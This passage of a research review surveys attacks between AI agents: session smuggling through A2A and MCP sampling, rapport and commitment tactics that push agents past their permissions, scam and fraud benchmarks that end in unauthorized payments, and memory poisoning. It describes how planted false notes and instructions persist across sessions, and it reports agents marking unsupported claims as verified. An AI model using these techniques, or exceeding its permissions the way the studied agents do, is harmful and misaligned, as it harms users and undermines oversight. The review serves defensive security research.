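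In one conversation, Nemotron looked up the record, withheld the five protected details in its first two replies, then posted them all in the third. A test that stopped after the first refusal would have counted this as a successful defence. The attacker's approach also affected disclosure, at least for GPT-OSS 120B. It disclosed at least one detail in 20 of 24 conversations when the attacker asked for its advice and steered it towards posting the details as the next step, compared with 11 of 24 when the attacker presented them as inputs to a shared task.

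Even a rare failure matters if the attacker can keep trying. At GLM 5.2's rate of one in 168, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 116 independent conversations.

### Can an MCP server do the same?

Unit 42 wrote that session smuggling exploits A2A's design "in ways that are not possible in MCP" because MCP servers lack session history and an AI model. That fairly described typical MCP servers, but the protocol allows servers to do much more.

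Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes how a server can now ask a client for input in the middle of a task. The client calls a tool, and the server replies that it needs more input. The client gathers the input and repeats the call with it attached. The server can then ask for something else, and this can continue until it has all the input it needs. With each request, the server can include a block of data that the client must return unchanged and must not try to read. This lets a server that stores nothing keep track of the exchange from one call to the next.

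A server can ask the client for input only while it is handling a request from that client, and only for kinds of input the client has declared it supports. The client may also decline. Many of these questions are meant for the user, who may notice an odd one. But the specification also lets the client gather answers from "other sources", and an official example in Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* passes each question to a function in the client's own code. Whether a person sees the question then depends on how the developer wrote that function.

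The lack of an AI model is not much of an obstacle for a server either, because a feature called sampling lets it send a prompt to the client's model and receive the response. Körbächer (2026) explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* that servers could already do this during a call before the July 2026 specification, and could also put questions to the user. Unit 42's claim was therefore too strong even when it appeared. The new specification discourages sampling in new software, but the feature still works for now.

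Unit 42 has since used sampling to attack a coding assistant. The researchers built an MCP server that summarised code as promised but added hidden instructions to the prompts it sent to the assistant's model. One instruction made the assistant talk like a pirate when it answered the user's later questions in the same conversation. Another led it to write a file the user had not asked for. The researchers tested only one assistant, and others might filter or display sampling requests differently.

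An MCP server can question the model without any of these features. It could return a question as an ordinary tool result and let the model answer in its next call, with an identifier linking the two. A2A still suits the attacker better, because client agents are built to take questions from a remote agent and normally answer without involving a person. But this difference comes from how developers use the two protocols, so an operator can't assume that an unfamiliar MCP server won't ask questions this way.

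### Comparing each turn with the original task

One of Unit 42's proposed defenses, context grounding, has the client agent record the purpose of the user's request at the start of the session, compare each of the remote agent's instructions with that purpose, and end the session if the conversation strays too far from it. This check might well have stopped the first demonstration, because a request for system instructions has little to do with market news. The share purchase is closer to that topic, so the check may have been less likely to stop it. Unit 42 does not report testing the check on either demonstration.

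But a request can be relevant without being necessary. The research assistant could have asked which shares the user owned so that it could cover them in the briefing. A human analyst might ask the same thing, and the answer would reveal the user's portfolio.

*ConVerse* suggests that such requests are also the most effective. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed unrelated details in 58% of attacks in the insurance tasks and 72% in the real estate tasks. The rates were 83% and 78% for details that were related to the task but unnecessary, and 94% and 91% for details that were useful in a general form but that the assistant should not have shared in full. A relevance check would work best against requests for unrelated details, which succeed least often, though still more than half the time.

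The last group poses a further problem, because the same question can have a safe answer and an unsafe one. In an example from Gomaa and colleagues, an estate agent asks about guest accommodation. The assistant should reply that the buyers need room for family visits, not that one buyer's parents come every month from Vancouver. A client agent that examines only incoming questions would miss the unsafe answer, so it would also have to check how much detail its own reply contains.

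Harmful actions can also be on topic. In one of the benchmark's attacks, the user wants to fit house viewings around existing appointments, and the service agent proposes cancelling a fertility consultation and a counselling session to reduce stress. The proposal concerns the user's calendar and house search, but it is the opposite of what the user asked for. To catch it, the check would have to compare the action with the user's instructions, not just with the subject of the conversation.

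If a language model does the comparing, it also has to read the hostile text. Some of the card attacks that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list instruct the screening model to return a verdict of harmless. A remote agent could put similar instructions in any of its messages.

### Showing the exchange to the user

Unit 42 also recommends letting users see what their agents are doing, for instance by displaying tool calls, live logs and a marker beside instructions from a remote agent. This would remove the attacker's fourth advantage. A user who asked for news and saw the agent call the share-buying tool would have good reason to object.

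However, activity can be visible without anyone noticing it. In the coding-assistant experiments, Unit 42 had the model generate a hidden story along with the code summary, at the user's expense. The story appeared in the server's raw output, but users had to expand that panel to see it. The model's summary also mentioned the unrequested file it had written, in a line that a user would probably skip. The first session-smuggling demonstration would have given the user 17 log entries to read about a news briefing, which is the kind of work people delegate such tasks to avoid.

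A display may also misidentify which agent is making a request. When one remote agent passes work to another, a request from the second agent travels back through the first, and A2A does not carry the identity of the agent that started it. Lotfi and colleagues describe a case where a distant agent asks for access to an outside service, and the user sees a request that appears to come from the agent they hired. Showing the full exchange between the user's agent and its immediate peer would not reveal the distant agent.

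A live log also has limited benefit because it can show a disclosure only after the agent has sent the message, and it may show a purchase only after it has gone through. To prevent either, the software has to pause before the action and ask the user through a channel that the agents can't influence.

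## Does earlier cooperation make an agent easier to steer?

Unit 42 warns that a hostile agent can build up false trust over several interactions. Experiments within single conversations support part of this warning. A few friendly exchanges make models easier to argue out of an answer, and reminding an agent of something it agreed to can lead it to exceed its permissions. But more cooperation does not always increase compliance, and none of the experiments tracks a relationship across sessions.

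### Small talk before an argument

In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) set up conversations between two copies of the same model. One copy tried to win the other's trust, and the researchers then measured how much the second trusted the first. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded.

The researchers tried three ways of building trust. In the first, the two copies made small talk for three turns each, on subjects unrelated to the later test. In the second, the researchers gave the trusting copy a prewritten friendly conversation, as if the copy had taken part in it. In the third, they described a relationship in that copy's system prompt, such as a long collaboration or an apprenticeship to a more experienced model. They also combined the system prompts with small talk.

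To measure persuasion, the researchers used 434 yes-or-no questions with arguments on both sides, such as whether the Moon has an atmosphere, and 1,225 questions about which of two political figures had done more good. For each question, they had the model write one message arguing against its usual answer. The trusting copy received that message both with and without the trust-building, so better arguments can't explain any difference in how often it switched answers.

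The models were easy to persuade even without any trust-building. Depending on the model, they switched on 36% to 78% of the disputed questions (about 58% on average) and 23% to 61% of the political ones (about 39%). The table shows how many percentage points each method added, averaged over the three models. The ranges cover different versions of the same method.

| Method | Disputed questions | Political figures |
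|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 15.5 to 18.1 | 5.4 to 9.9 |
| Prewritten conversation | 9.3 to 16.1 | −0.2 to 8.7 |
| System prompt describing a relationship | 10.3 to 20.0 | 5.2 to 17.1 |
| The same system prompts, plus small talk | 17.9 to 25.4 | 9.3 to 16.4 |
| System prompt saying only that the other party is a language model | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Small talk produced similar gains on the disputed questions whether it consisted of jokes, compliments, questions or offers of help, and so did small talk from a copy with no instructions on how to be friendly. Buyl and colleagues suggest that a model may need no coaching in how to build rapport. However, they compared friendly conversation only with no conversation, not with a dull or hostile one of the same length, so any earlier conversation might have had much the same effect.

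The prewritten conversations also give little reason to think that a longer relationship makes a model more persuadable. The three that portrayed established partners, such as two podcasters planning their next episodes, each added between 9 and 12 points on the disputed questions, while the three that portrayed strangers getting to know each other each added about 16. Six scripts are too few to settle the matter, and invented histories, such as one in which the model discusses its new microphone, may have seemed implausible to a language model.

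The effect of small talk doesn't seem specific to peers either. The trusting copy received the other copy's messages where a user's would normally go, and nobody told it that it was talking to an AI. When the researchers told it, small talk added 16.9 points, compared with 17.4 when they didn't. A hostile agent can therefore benefit from small talk, but probably no more than a person could.

The results for system prompts are harder to attribute to trust. One prompt described the model as "open to persuasion", and the most effective one told the model to approach the other party with humility and a desire to learn. A model that then changed its mind may just have been following instructions.

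### Stated trust and behaviour

Buyl and colleagues measured trust in two other ways. They gave the trusting copy an 18-question scale that psychologists use with couples, covering dependability, predictability and faith in the partner. They then had it play 36 short investment games, in which it chose whether to cooperate, or how much of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 to hand over or put into a joint project.

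Small talk raised the faith scores by 7 to 15 points out of 100 but had little consistent effect on dependability. It also did not reliably make the models more willing to risk money. With $100,000 at stake, the average change ranged from a 10-point fall to a 6-point rise, depending on the style of small talk, and DeepSeek-V3 became noticeably more cautious.

For each measure, the researchers ranked 24 versions of their methods by how much they raised the score, then calculated how closely the rankings correlated. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The two persuasion tests produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.88. Correlations ranged from −0.34 to 0.13 between the questionnaire scales and the persuasion tests, and from −0.54 to −0.04 between the questionnaire scales and the investment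 games.

Almost every version raised both the faith score and the persuasion rate, so these negative figures do not mean that building trust made models harder to persuade. However, the versions with the largest effect on one measure often had little effect on the other. The apprentice prompt, for example, raised persuasion on the disputed questions by 20 points and faith by less than one. A script about two gaming friends raised faith by almost 16 points, more than any other version, but persuasion by only 11.5.

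With 24 versions, a correlation has to be above about 0.4 or below about -0.4 to be distinguishable from chance. Only two of the correlations between the questionnaire and behaviour are that strong, and both involve the $1,000 games. It is safer to conclude that stated trust failed to predict behaviour than that it predicted the opposite.

Buyl and colleagues suspect that the stated trust comes mainly from social cues and sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. When a friendly partner asks whether the model trusts it, the polite answer is yes. Politeness may have much less effect on whether the model gives up a belief when the partner argues against it.

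The measures may also explain some of the mismatch. DeepSeek-V3 gave nearly the same questionnaire answers whatever came before, and the models' answers about dependability were mostly neutral, which is reasonable after three turns of chat. Some of the games tested generosity as much as trust. In one, the model was simply asked whether it would like to give the other party some money, with no promise of a return.

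An operator learns little by asking an agent whether it trusts a peer, because an agent that gives a guarded answer may still be easy to persuade. A better test would be to present the agent with a false claim from that peer and see whether it accepts the claim.

### Reminding an agent of what it agreed to

People are more likely to grant a large request if they have already granted a small one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) describes an experiment in which 52.8% of people who had carried out a small request agreed to a larger one, compared with 22.2% of people who received only the larger request.

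Boots tested a related tactic on agents. A coordinator agent had to prepare a short brief about an event or a resource, while other agents handled the research, checking and publishing. The coordinator first agreed to prepare the brief, cite its sources and have the evidence reviewed separately. A hostile peer then proposed releasing the brief to outsiders, which the user had not approved. The test software blocked every unauthorized release, so Boots counted how often the coordinator requested one.

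Boots ran 60 matched pairs of episodes. Both episodes in a pair had the same agreement, proposal and permissions, but the peer cited the agreement as a reason to go ahead in only one of them. Citing it raised the number of episodes with an unauthorized request from 26 to 58. In 32 pairs, the coordinator exceeded its permissions only when the peer cited the agreement, and the reverse never happened. The coordinator's final brief was correct and properly supported in all of these episodes, so checking its facts would not have revealed the problem.

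The Lisbon hotel's booking agent could use the same tactic by reminding the travel agent that it had agreed to arrange the room, then presenting payment as the next step. The agreement would be real, but the user's instruction to pay nothing in advance would still apply.

Boots also ran 60 episodes with no earlier dialogue, and another 60 in which the coordinator had only acknowledged a message from the peer. The results don't fit a simple account of how cooperation affects compliance.

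| Earlier dialogue | Episodes with an unauthorized request | Episodes with the required work completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Acknowledgement only | 4 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Agreement, not invoked later | 26 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Agreement, invoked later | 58 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

When the coordinator had no history with the peer, it made an unauthorized request in every episode. It committed far fewer violations when the two had an agreement that the peer did not invoke, which is the reverse of the human result. Earlier cooperation therefore does not always make an agent more compliant. The experiment shows that the way a peer invokes a shared history can matter, but not that more history makes an agent easier to steer.

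Perhaps the agreement restrained the coordinator, which had promised to have the evidence reviewed and to mark unsupported claims as uncertain. Having that promise in its context may have kept it closer to its task. The peer's later appeal could then have led the coordinator to treat the same promise as a reason to go further. But the episodes without history also differed in the rest of their earlier dialogue, so Boots does not treat this comparison as a clean test.

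The coordinator made few unauthorized requests in the acknowledgement episodes partly because it did little of its job, so the low figure is not evidence of safety. It never ordered the research and checking it needed, and in 38 of the 60 episodes it marked claims as verified without support. The lowest disclosure rates in *ConVerse* have the same problem.

Even in the matched comparison, the messages differed in more than the mention of an agreement. In the example Boots prints, the neutral message ends by asking the coordinator to review the proposal on its merits. The other message instead ends by saying that the earlier agreement supports verifying the details for external release. This removes the request for independent review and repeats the action the peer wants, and either change could have increased compliance. Boots acknowledges that the appeal may have strengthened the request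 as an instruction, and recommends testing other wordings of the same length.

All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Boots also turned off the model's option to reason before answering. The effect appeared in both tasks, with the count rising from 17 to 30 of 30 episodes for the event brief and from 9 to 28 of 30 for the resource brief. Two tasks and one small model are not enough to estimate how often a current commercial agent would respond the same way.

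Other research makes it plausible that larger models respond to commitment too, although in most of these studies a user made the requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which commitment was the most effective of several persuasion techniques. It also cites attacks that moved from innocuous requests to harmful ones over several turns and succeeded 84% to 94% of the time on average. These attacks changed the content of the requests, so they don't isolate the effect of having agreed to something earlier.

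### Claims of authority

Boots ran a similar comparison to see whether claiming an official role would help a hostile peer. In some episodes, the peer's request included a clause that presented it as the verification coordinator and certified the claim it wanted the other agent to accept. In matched episodes, the peer made the same request without that clause. The experiment had two parts, one about evidence and the other about permission.

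When the necessary evidence was missing, the agent never marked an unsupported claim as verified in the 60 episodes with the claim of authority or the 60 without it. When the user had not approved the release, the agent requested it in all 60 episodes of each kind. The claim of authority had no measurable effect in either part, but one result is more informative than the other.

The permission result cannot be used to judge the influence of authority, because the agent was already asking for the release every time and could not do so more often. The evidence result is more useful because the rate could have risen from zero but did not. If the 60 episodes are a fair sample of such cases, the true rate with the claim of authority is probably below about 5%. This applies only to the wording, model and tasks that Boots tested.

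A difference in rank may still affect an agent when it is built into the roles from the start. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports an experiment in which one agent asked another for something it should refuse. Agents were more likely to comply when the requester had been given higher status than when it had been given lower status. A GPT-5 model judged compliance, and human annotators agreed with it in 80% of the cases they checked. The researchers assigned these ranks, whereas the hostile peer in Boots's experiment only asserted its role. An agent might reasonably give more weight to a role its operator has set, but the operator could not have intended that to cover unsafe requests.

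An attacker may also succeed without any rank or relationship. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of these requests, refusing only those that looked openly suspicious, and disclosed 124 email records. Because the requesters were people, the result can't show how the agents would treat another agent. But it suggests that earlier cooperation can add little when agents already help strangers this readily.

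### Scam conversations and staged fraud

Fraudsters often start by building trust with the people they target, and two larger studies ran this kind of attack between models. In both, the attacker posed as a person rather than a peer agent.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, produced 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese. In each, one model played a scammer, such as a fake investment adviser or customer service agent, and another played an ordinary person. The study covered ten types of fraud, paired eight models in both roles, and limited each conversation to ten turns. Two annotators checked every outcome.

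The scam succeeded in 4.1% of the Chinese conversations and 5.4% of the English ones. The target recognised the scam in roughly a third of all conversations, and many others reached the turn limit without a result. Another 28% in Chinese and 21% in English broke down, mainly because they triggered a model's safety rules. Excluding these conversations, the success rates were about 6% and 7%. Among the targets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to what the scammer wanted in 0.4% of its Chinese conversations, while Qwen-Max did so in 16.5% of its English ones.

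In one successful scam, the target asked several times for proof that an investment platform was legitimate, then asked to start with a smaller amount. The scammer agreed, and by the seventh turn the target had promised to open an account and make a test deposit. Being able to start small settled the target's doubts, even though it had received no proof.

Yuan and colleagues found that the scammers tried to build rapport in 17% of the Chinese conversations and 20% of the English ones. The scammers tried to use a target's earlier commitments to keep it cooperating about twice as often. The study did not compare otherwise identical scams with and without these tactics, so it doesn't show whether either one worked. The targets were also playing people and had no tools, so a scam succeeded if the target only said it would do something.

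*SEA* (He, Han et al., 2026) tested agents that could take actions. Its benchmark has 320 tasks in which a personal assistant has access to a simulated user's payment apps, contacts and passwords. The attacker, run on GPT-5.4, could only send messages from outside and usually posed as someone the user trusted, such as their mother. An attack succeeded if the assistant made an unauthorized payment or leaked sensitive information.

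All 11 models failed on some tasks. On the Chinese tasks, attack success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B. On the English tasks, which did not include GPT-6, they ranged from 38.8% against Gemini 3.1 to 94.4% against Seed 2.0. GPT-5.4 had the second-lowest rate in Chinese, at 18.1%, but it also refused 45% of legitimate requests in a separate Chinese test, so its low rate was partly due to refusing more requests of all kinds.

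These rates are much higher than those in the scam conversations, but the two studies are too different to compare directly. The attackers in *SEA* often knew private details about the user, and many conversations lasted 30 turns or more. In half of the tasks, the assistant either could not check the attacker's story or reached an accomplice who confirmed it.

The attacks in *SEA* were designed to turn small acts of cooperation into larger ones. The attacker spent its first three turns building trust, then asked for a small sum, such as $50 for hospital parking, and later for larger sums. In one Chinese conversation, GLM-5 made six payments at the request of a supposed relative, growing from 50 to 5,000 yuan. But it still didn't accept every request, since it refused to link a payment account through a page the attacker had sent. He et al. attribute such losses to agents judging each payment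 separately, without considering the growing total.

That explanation is plausible, though the benchmark can't confirm it. Success rates rose sharply in the tasks with long sequences of requests, but in those tasks the attacker also knew more about the user and the assistant had no honest source to check with. Any of these three differences could explain the rise.

A comparison between human-written attacks and attacks written by other models has a similar limitation. Against Qwen3-8B, the human-written attacks succeeded 84.3% of the time, and the best set of model-written attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time. The model-written attacks often demanded large sums without building up to them, but they also cited nonexistent facts and had less emotional appeal, so the lack of buildup may not explain the whole gap.

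The assistants rarely checked claims, even when they could. Their instructions told them to verify suspicious requests independently, but on the Chinese tasks they checked an average of only about 15% of the claims that called for it. Checking could also backfire. In one English conversation, DeepSeek-V4 contacted all five people or organizations it could ask, received false confirmation from the attacker's accomplices, and treated its earlier checks as a reason to trust the attacker. It sent $6,550 in six payments.

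### One session or many?

All of this evidence comes from single conversations. Buyl and colleagues excluded persistent memory and reputation scores to study conversational history alone. Boots placed the agreement and the later appeal in the same dialogue. Yuan and colleagues warn that contact lasting a month might bring out tactics and failures that don't appear in ten turns. The attackers in *SEA* claimed years of family ties, but each had to establish its identity within one conversation.

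In some of these experiments, the model is merely told that it has a long relationship with the other party. Adding a system prompt that described the other party as a long-time collaborator the model had talked with many times raised persuasion on the disputed questions by 10.3 points. Three turns of small talk raised it further. The prompt contained no record of what the collaborator had said before or whether it had been right, so the model had no basis for judging the collaborator's reliability.

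A real relationship could provide that record. If the travel agent remembers 20 sessions in which a hotel's agent quoted accurate prices, it has some reason to trust the next quote. An attacker would have to behave honestly for some time to earn that trust. It is still unknown whether a good record on prices would also make agents more likely to make payments the user has not approved.

A direct test would have one peer deal honestly with an agent over many sessions and then send it an unauthorized request. Other agents would receive the same request from a stranger, or from a peer that had been in contact just as often but had done nothing useful. Comparison with the stranger would show whether any history matters, and comparison with the unhelpful peer would show whether good conduct matters beyond familiarity. The test would also need to vary what the agent stores, since a note calling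 the peer reliable could have a different effect from a list of its past quotes.

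## How does a peer's influence carry over into later sessions?

A peer can affect a later session that it is absent from if the agent has stored something from an earlier one. The agent may have stored a false claim or hostile instruction from the peer, or a decision to trust the peer. Several experiments measure the effect of stored claims and instructions, although in most of them the researchers planted the content in a document or tool result rather than having a peer send it. There is much less evidence on the effect of stored decisions to trust a peer.

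### From a message to a memory

Suppose the Lisbon hotel's booking agent ends a routine reply by mentioning that the user's employer wants its staff to prepay for hotels. The user has ruled out paying in advance, so the travel agent doesn't act on this and books the room correctly. When the session ends, the travel agent's software summarises it and stores a note that the employer's policy is to prepay. A month later, the user asks for a room in Porto and says nothing about payment. The software finds the note and copies it into the context window. The travel agent treats the note as something it knows about the user and pays in advance.

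Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write this cycle as two steps that fit many memory systems. Before session t, the software retrieves context for the user's request:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

After the session, it updates the memory:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here, Mₜ is the content of memory after session t, and M₀ is empty. xₜ is the user's request, and τₜ is the full record of the session, including the request, the agent's actions, their results and its final response. ρ is the retrieval method, and U is the writing process. If Lisbon is session 1 and Porto is session 5, the booking agent's remark is part of τ₁, and the note enters M₁. The travel agent reads the note in c₅ and sees only what U kept of the remark.

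*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways content can enter an agent's memory. The first is an explicit instruction to remember something, and it is the only one that needs text that looks like a command. The agent may also follow a standing rule in its system prompt to save useful information, summarise a conversation when the context window fills up or the session ends, or turn a finished task into a procedure for reuse.

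A hostile peer may be especially effective against agents that store summaries in memory. Dash and colleagues repeated a false claim across an agent's inputs so that the summarising model would treat it as important. The claim entered memory in 45% of cases on one agent and 85% on another. A peer can spread the repetition over a dozen messages, which is more natural than repeating a claim within a single web page.

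Summaries also tend to omit where a claim came from. Dash and colleagues point out that summarization prompts typically include no instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. In the Lisbon case, the summary drops the words "according to the hotel's agent" and presents the agent's claim as policy. A person reviewing the history may not notice the omission. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that history displays show when a statement appeared, but not whether it came from the user, a tool, a document or another agent.

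### How the rates combine

To cause harm in a later session, the content has to pass three stages. The agent must write it to memory, retrieve it and act on it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the travel agent's software writes the prepayment note. In each later session, there is a 60% chance that it retrieves the note and, if it does, a 70% chance that the agent acts on it. These figures are only illustrative. Once the note is in memory, the chance of a harmful payment in any one session is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The chance of at least one in five later sessions is

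0.9 × (1 − 0.58^5) ≈ 0.84

or about 84%. A test that stopped after one later session would have put the risk at 38%.

The software writes the note once but can retrieve it and act on it in every session. Halving the chance of writing would therefore cut the five-session risk to 42%, whereas halving the chance of acting would cut it only to 62%. The calculation treats sessions as independent, but real sessions often aren't. For example, the software will probably retrieve a note about hotels in most hotel bookings and in few other tasks.

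### Memories planted by a teammate

Two studies used a hostile agent to plant the content. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) had a team of three agents answer a series of multiple-choice questions, discussing each one in two rounds before voting. Whenever the team answered correctly, the software stored the whole discussion. Before each new question, it showed every agent the three stored discussions most similar to that question.

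One of the three agents was malicious. It could see a future question in advance and tried to make the team choose a particular wrong answer to it. On up to three of the ten earlier questions, it worked normally but added a false "correction" that was worded to apply only to the future question. The team could still answer the earlier questions correctly and store the discussions as successes. The malicious agent never had direct access to the memory.

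The table gives results for GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on three sets of questions. It includes only the questions that the team answered correctly when not under attack.

| | Reasoning | Medicine | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False correction stored | 98.8% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Retrieved, once stored | 86.6% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Wrong answer chosen, once retrieved | 38.0% | 80.3% | 82.5% |
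| Whole attack | 32.5% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Whole attack, malicious agent absent from the last question | 22.9% | 49.3% | 60.2% |
| Same correction made directly, with nothing in memory | 3.6% | 11.9% | 18.1% |

The attack worked least well on reasoning questions, where honest agents could work out the answer again themselves. Memory made the attack much more effective on all three sets. The other agents usually rejected a correction that the malicious agent made directly, but they often followed the same correction when they found it in the record of an earlier success, even if the malicious agent was no longer there. In one medical case, an honest agent acknowledged the evidence for the right answer but chose the wrong one because it was following the stored guidance.

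Ahn and Chang conclude that the claim gained credibility from the team's success. That is plausible, but the timing also differed. A stored correction reached the honest agents before the first round, while a direct one reached them in the second, after they had answered. Agents may be harder to persuade once they have given an answer. Showing them the same text before the first round, labelled as a teammate's message, would separate the two explanations.

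The attacker in the study also had unusual advantages, because it knew the exact question, the wrong answer it wanted and the order of the tasks. The Lisbon booking agent could only guess that the travel agent would book more hotels. The agents in the study also had no tools, so the study shows that a teammate can plant a false belief but doesn't show that it can cause a payment.

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of eight agents, three of them hostile. The hostile agents left notes that looked like useful experience, either through ordinary work or by placing them directly in a memory store they could reach. In one test, agents chose actions in simulated apps. Without a defence, about 35% of the honest agents' final outputs both drew on a poisoned memory and failed the task when the team ran on Qwen3.5-122B, and about 69% did so on Gemma 4 31B. These figures don't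 show how often an ordinary message planted the memory, because some of the notes never passed through a conversation. They also count any failure, whether or not it was the one the attacker wanted.

### Memories planted through documents and tools

Most of the other evidence comes from attackers who never interacted with the agent directly. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) added text to documents to make an assistant store a false fact about its user. They tested six models from earlier in 2026, all of which now have newer successors. They searched for wording that worked across many documents by having one model propose versions and another explain why unsuccessful ones failed.

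Of the 700 planted memories, 200 were meant to change an agent's actions, such as how it handled files. When the models decided what to store, GPT-5.4 stored these memories in 97% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. The researchers then measured the later stages separately, with the false memory already in place. On requests related to the memory, the software retrieved it 94% to 98% of the time, and the models acted on a retrieved memory in 60% to 89% of cases. (The paper's introduction calls the 60% to 89% range a retrieval rate, but the results show that it measures use.) On unrelated requests, retrieval fell to between 13% and 18%.

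With all three stages combined, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of sessions with a related request, depending on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the live web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They chose these 25 from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that the attacks also work on real products, but not that they usually succeed against Claude.

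Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the false memories but acted on 60% of those it retrieved. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in Claude Opus 4.6 when false memories were planted through ordinary conversation. The attack succeeded 88% of the time when a separate program decided what to store and Claude only answered questions from the stored memories. It succeeded 12% of the time on Hermes, an open-source agent in which Claude also decided what to store. The two tests used different agents and tasks, but they suggest that a model can be much more careful about what it stores than about what it finds in memory. An operator who lets a separate program decide what to store may lose that protection.

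Dash and colleagues planted content in web pages, emails, files and similar material read by two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. The 3,240 test cases included direct commands, false facts that looked routine and invented records of past successes. The harmful content entered memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Once in memory, it changed the agent's behaviour in a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Dash and colleagues call this second figure a retrieval rate, but it measures how often the agent both retrieved the content and acted on it.

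Hermes is more exposed partly because it loads a copy of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Hermes also saves to memory more readily. False facts framed as ordinary policy, like the prepayment note, entered memory in 65% of cases on Hermes and 8% on OpenClaw.

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) measured only how often an agent retrieved poisoned records. The attack used a README file, the introductory document of a software project, to make an agent running on GPT-4o build a memory of 110 past "successes". Ten of them recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as marking a failed check as passed. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent made 48 retrievals, and 23 of them returned one of those ten records. So an attacker can get a few records read very often by phrasing them like common requests.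 The study does not report how often the agent built the memory or followed the bad advice, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

### One tool result, many sessions

Yang and colleagues followed a piece of hostile text through long series of tasks. The text arrived once, at the end of a tool result in the first session, and the attacker did nothing after that. The main test used 93 series averaging almost nine sessions each, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and five memory systems.

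All five memory systems usually stored the text, but they differed widely in how often they retrieved it. A-MEM, which searches notes on whole sessions, retrieved it in 90% of later sessions. Graphiti, which returns short facts about how things are related, retrieved it in 33%. When the text was retrieved, the agent followed it in only 14% to 24% of sessions. Optimizing the wording for each memory system raised this range to between 29% and 64%.

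A test that ended with the first session would have missed most of the harm. With optimized text and Graphiti, the agent obeyed in 4% of first sessions, but in 30% of the series it obeyed at least once in a later session.

The 84% in the illustrative case could be too high because it assumes that sessions are independent. With the original wording and a memory system called Letta, the agent followed the text in 15% of later sessions, but these sessions all fell within 17% of the series. If the sessions had been independent, the harm would have reached far more of the series. Once the agent followed the text in one session, it seems to have kept doing so in later sessions of the same series. An operator with many agents would therefore see fewer affected agents than the simple calculation predicts, but more repeated harm from each.

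Poisoned memories also produced new ones. If an agent acts on a false note, the record of that session may repeat the falsehood, and the software may store it again. With the original wording, new or rewritten entries played a part in 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved hostile content, compared with 37% to 63% with optimized wording. In the Porto case, the travel agent might store a record that it prepaid successfully, and the next session would then find a precedent for prepaying as well as the policy.

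### Instructions already in an agent's files

Coding agents often keep their memory in plain text files that both the user and the agent can edit. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, put hostile instructions directly into such files and tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with two models each. They measured whether the agents followed the instructions and whether the instructions persisted, but not whether an attacker could get them into the files. In informal attempts, they found it hard to make the agents change these files through outside content. But users may add hostile instructions themselves by copying a stranger's configuration from a public repository.

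One instruction was to write code that exposed the user's private login key, another was to use an outdated software package with known flaws, and a third was to include a particular credit card in any financial advice. The table shows how often the agent complied in a single session, out of ten trials.

| Model | Expose the key | Install the package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
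| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models refused to expose the key but usually installed the package, which looks like routine setup. A peer's instruction may last longer if it resembles ordinary working practice. But each instruction was in a different file, which could explain part of the difference. Ten trials is also a small sample, since a model that complied a quarter of the time would still refuse all ten about 6% of the time.

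Models that refused an instruction did not always remove it. In a further test with three sessions, Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but the instruction to expose it was still in the file at the end of all ten trials. In the credit card case, Opus told the user that the rule looked like an injection and offered to delete it, but usually left it there. Leaving the rule in place respects the user's control over the file, but a weaker model could then find it in the next session. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but in one case it copied the instruction into its most trusted file and told the user to install the package.

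An agent's own work can make the next attack easier. In the same three-session test, Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of first attempts and 100% of second ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the code from the first attempt, which made the second look like normal practice for the project.

### What the document studies imply about peers

The table lists the rates for each stage. The figures from Pulipaka and colleagues are for memories about actions, when the model controlled its own memory and the later request was on a related subject. The last column gives the share of retrieved memories that the agent acted on, except for Dash and colleagues, whose figure is a share of all memories written.

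| Study | Source of the content | Written | Retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
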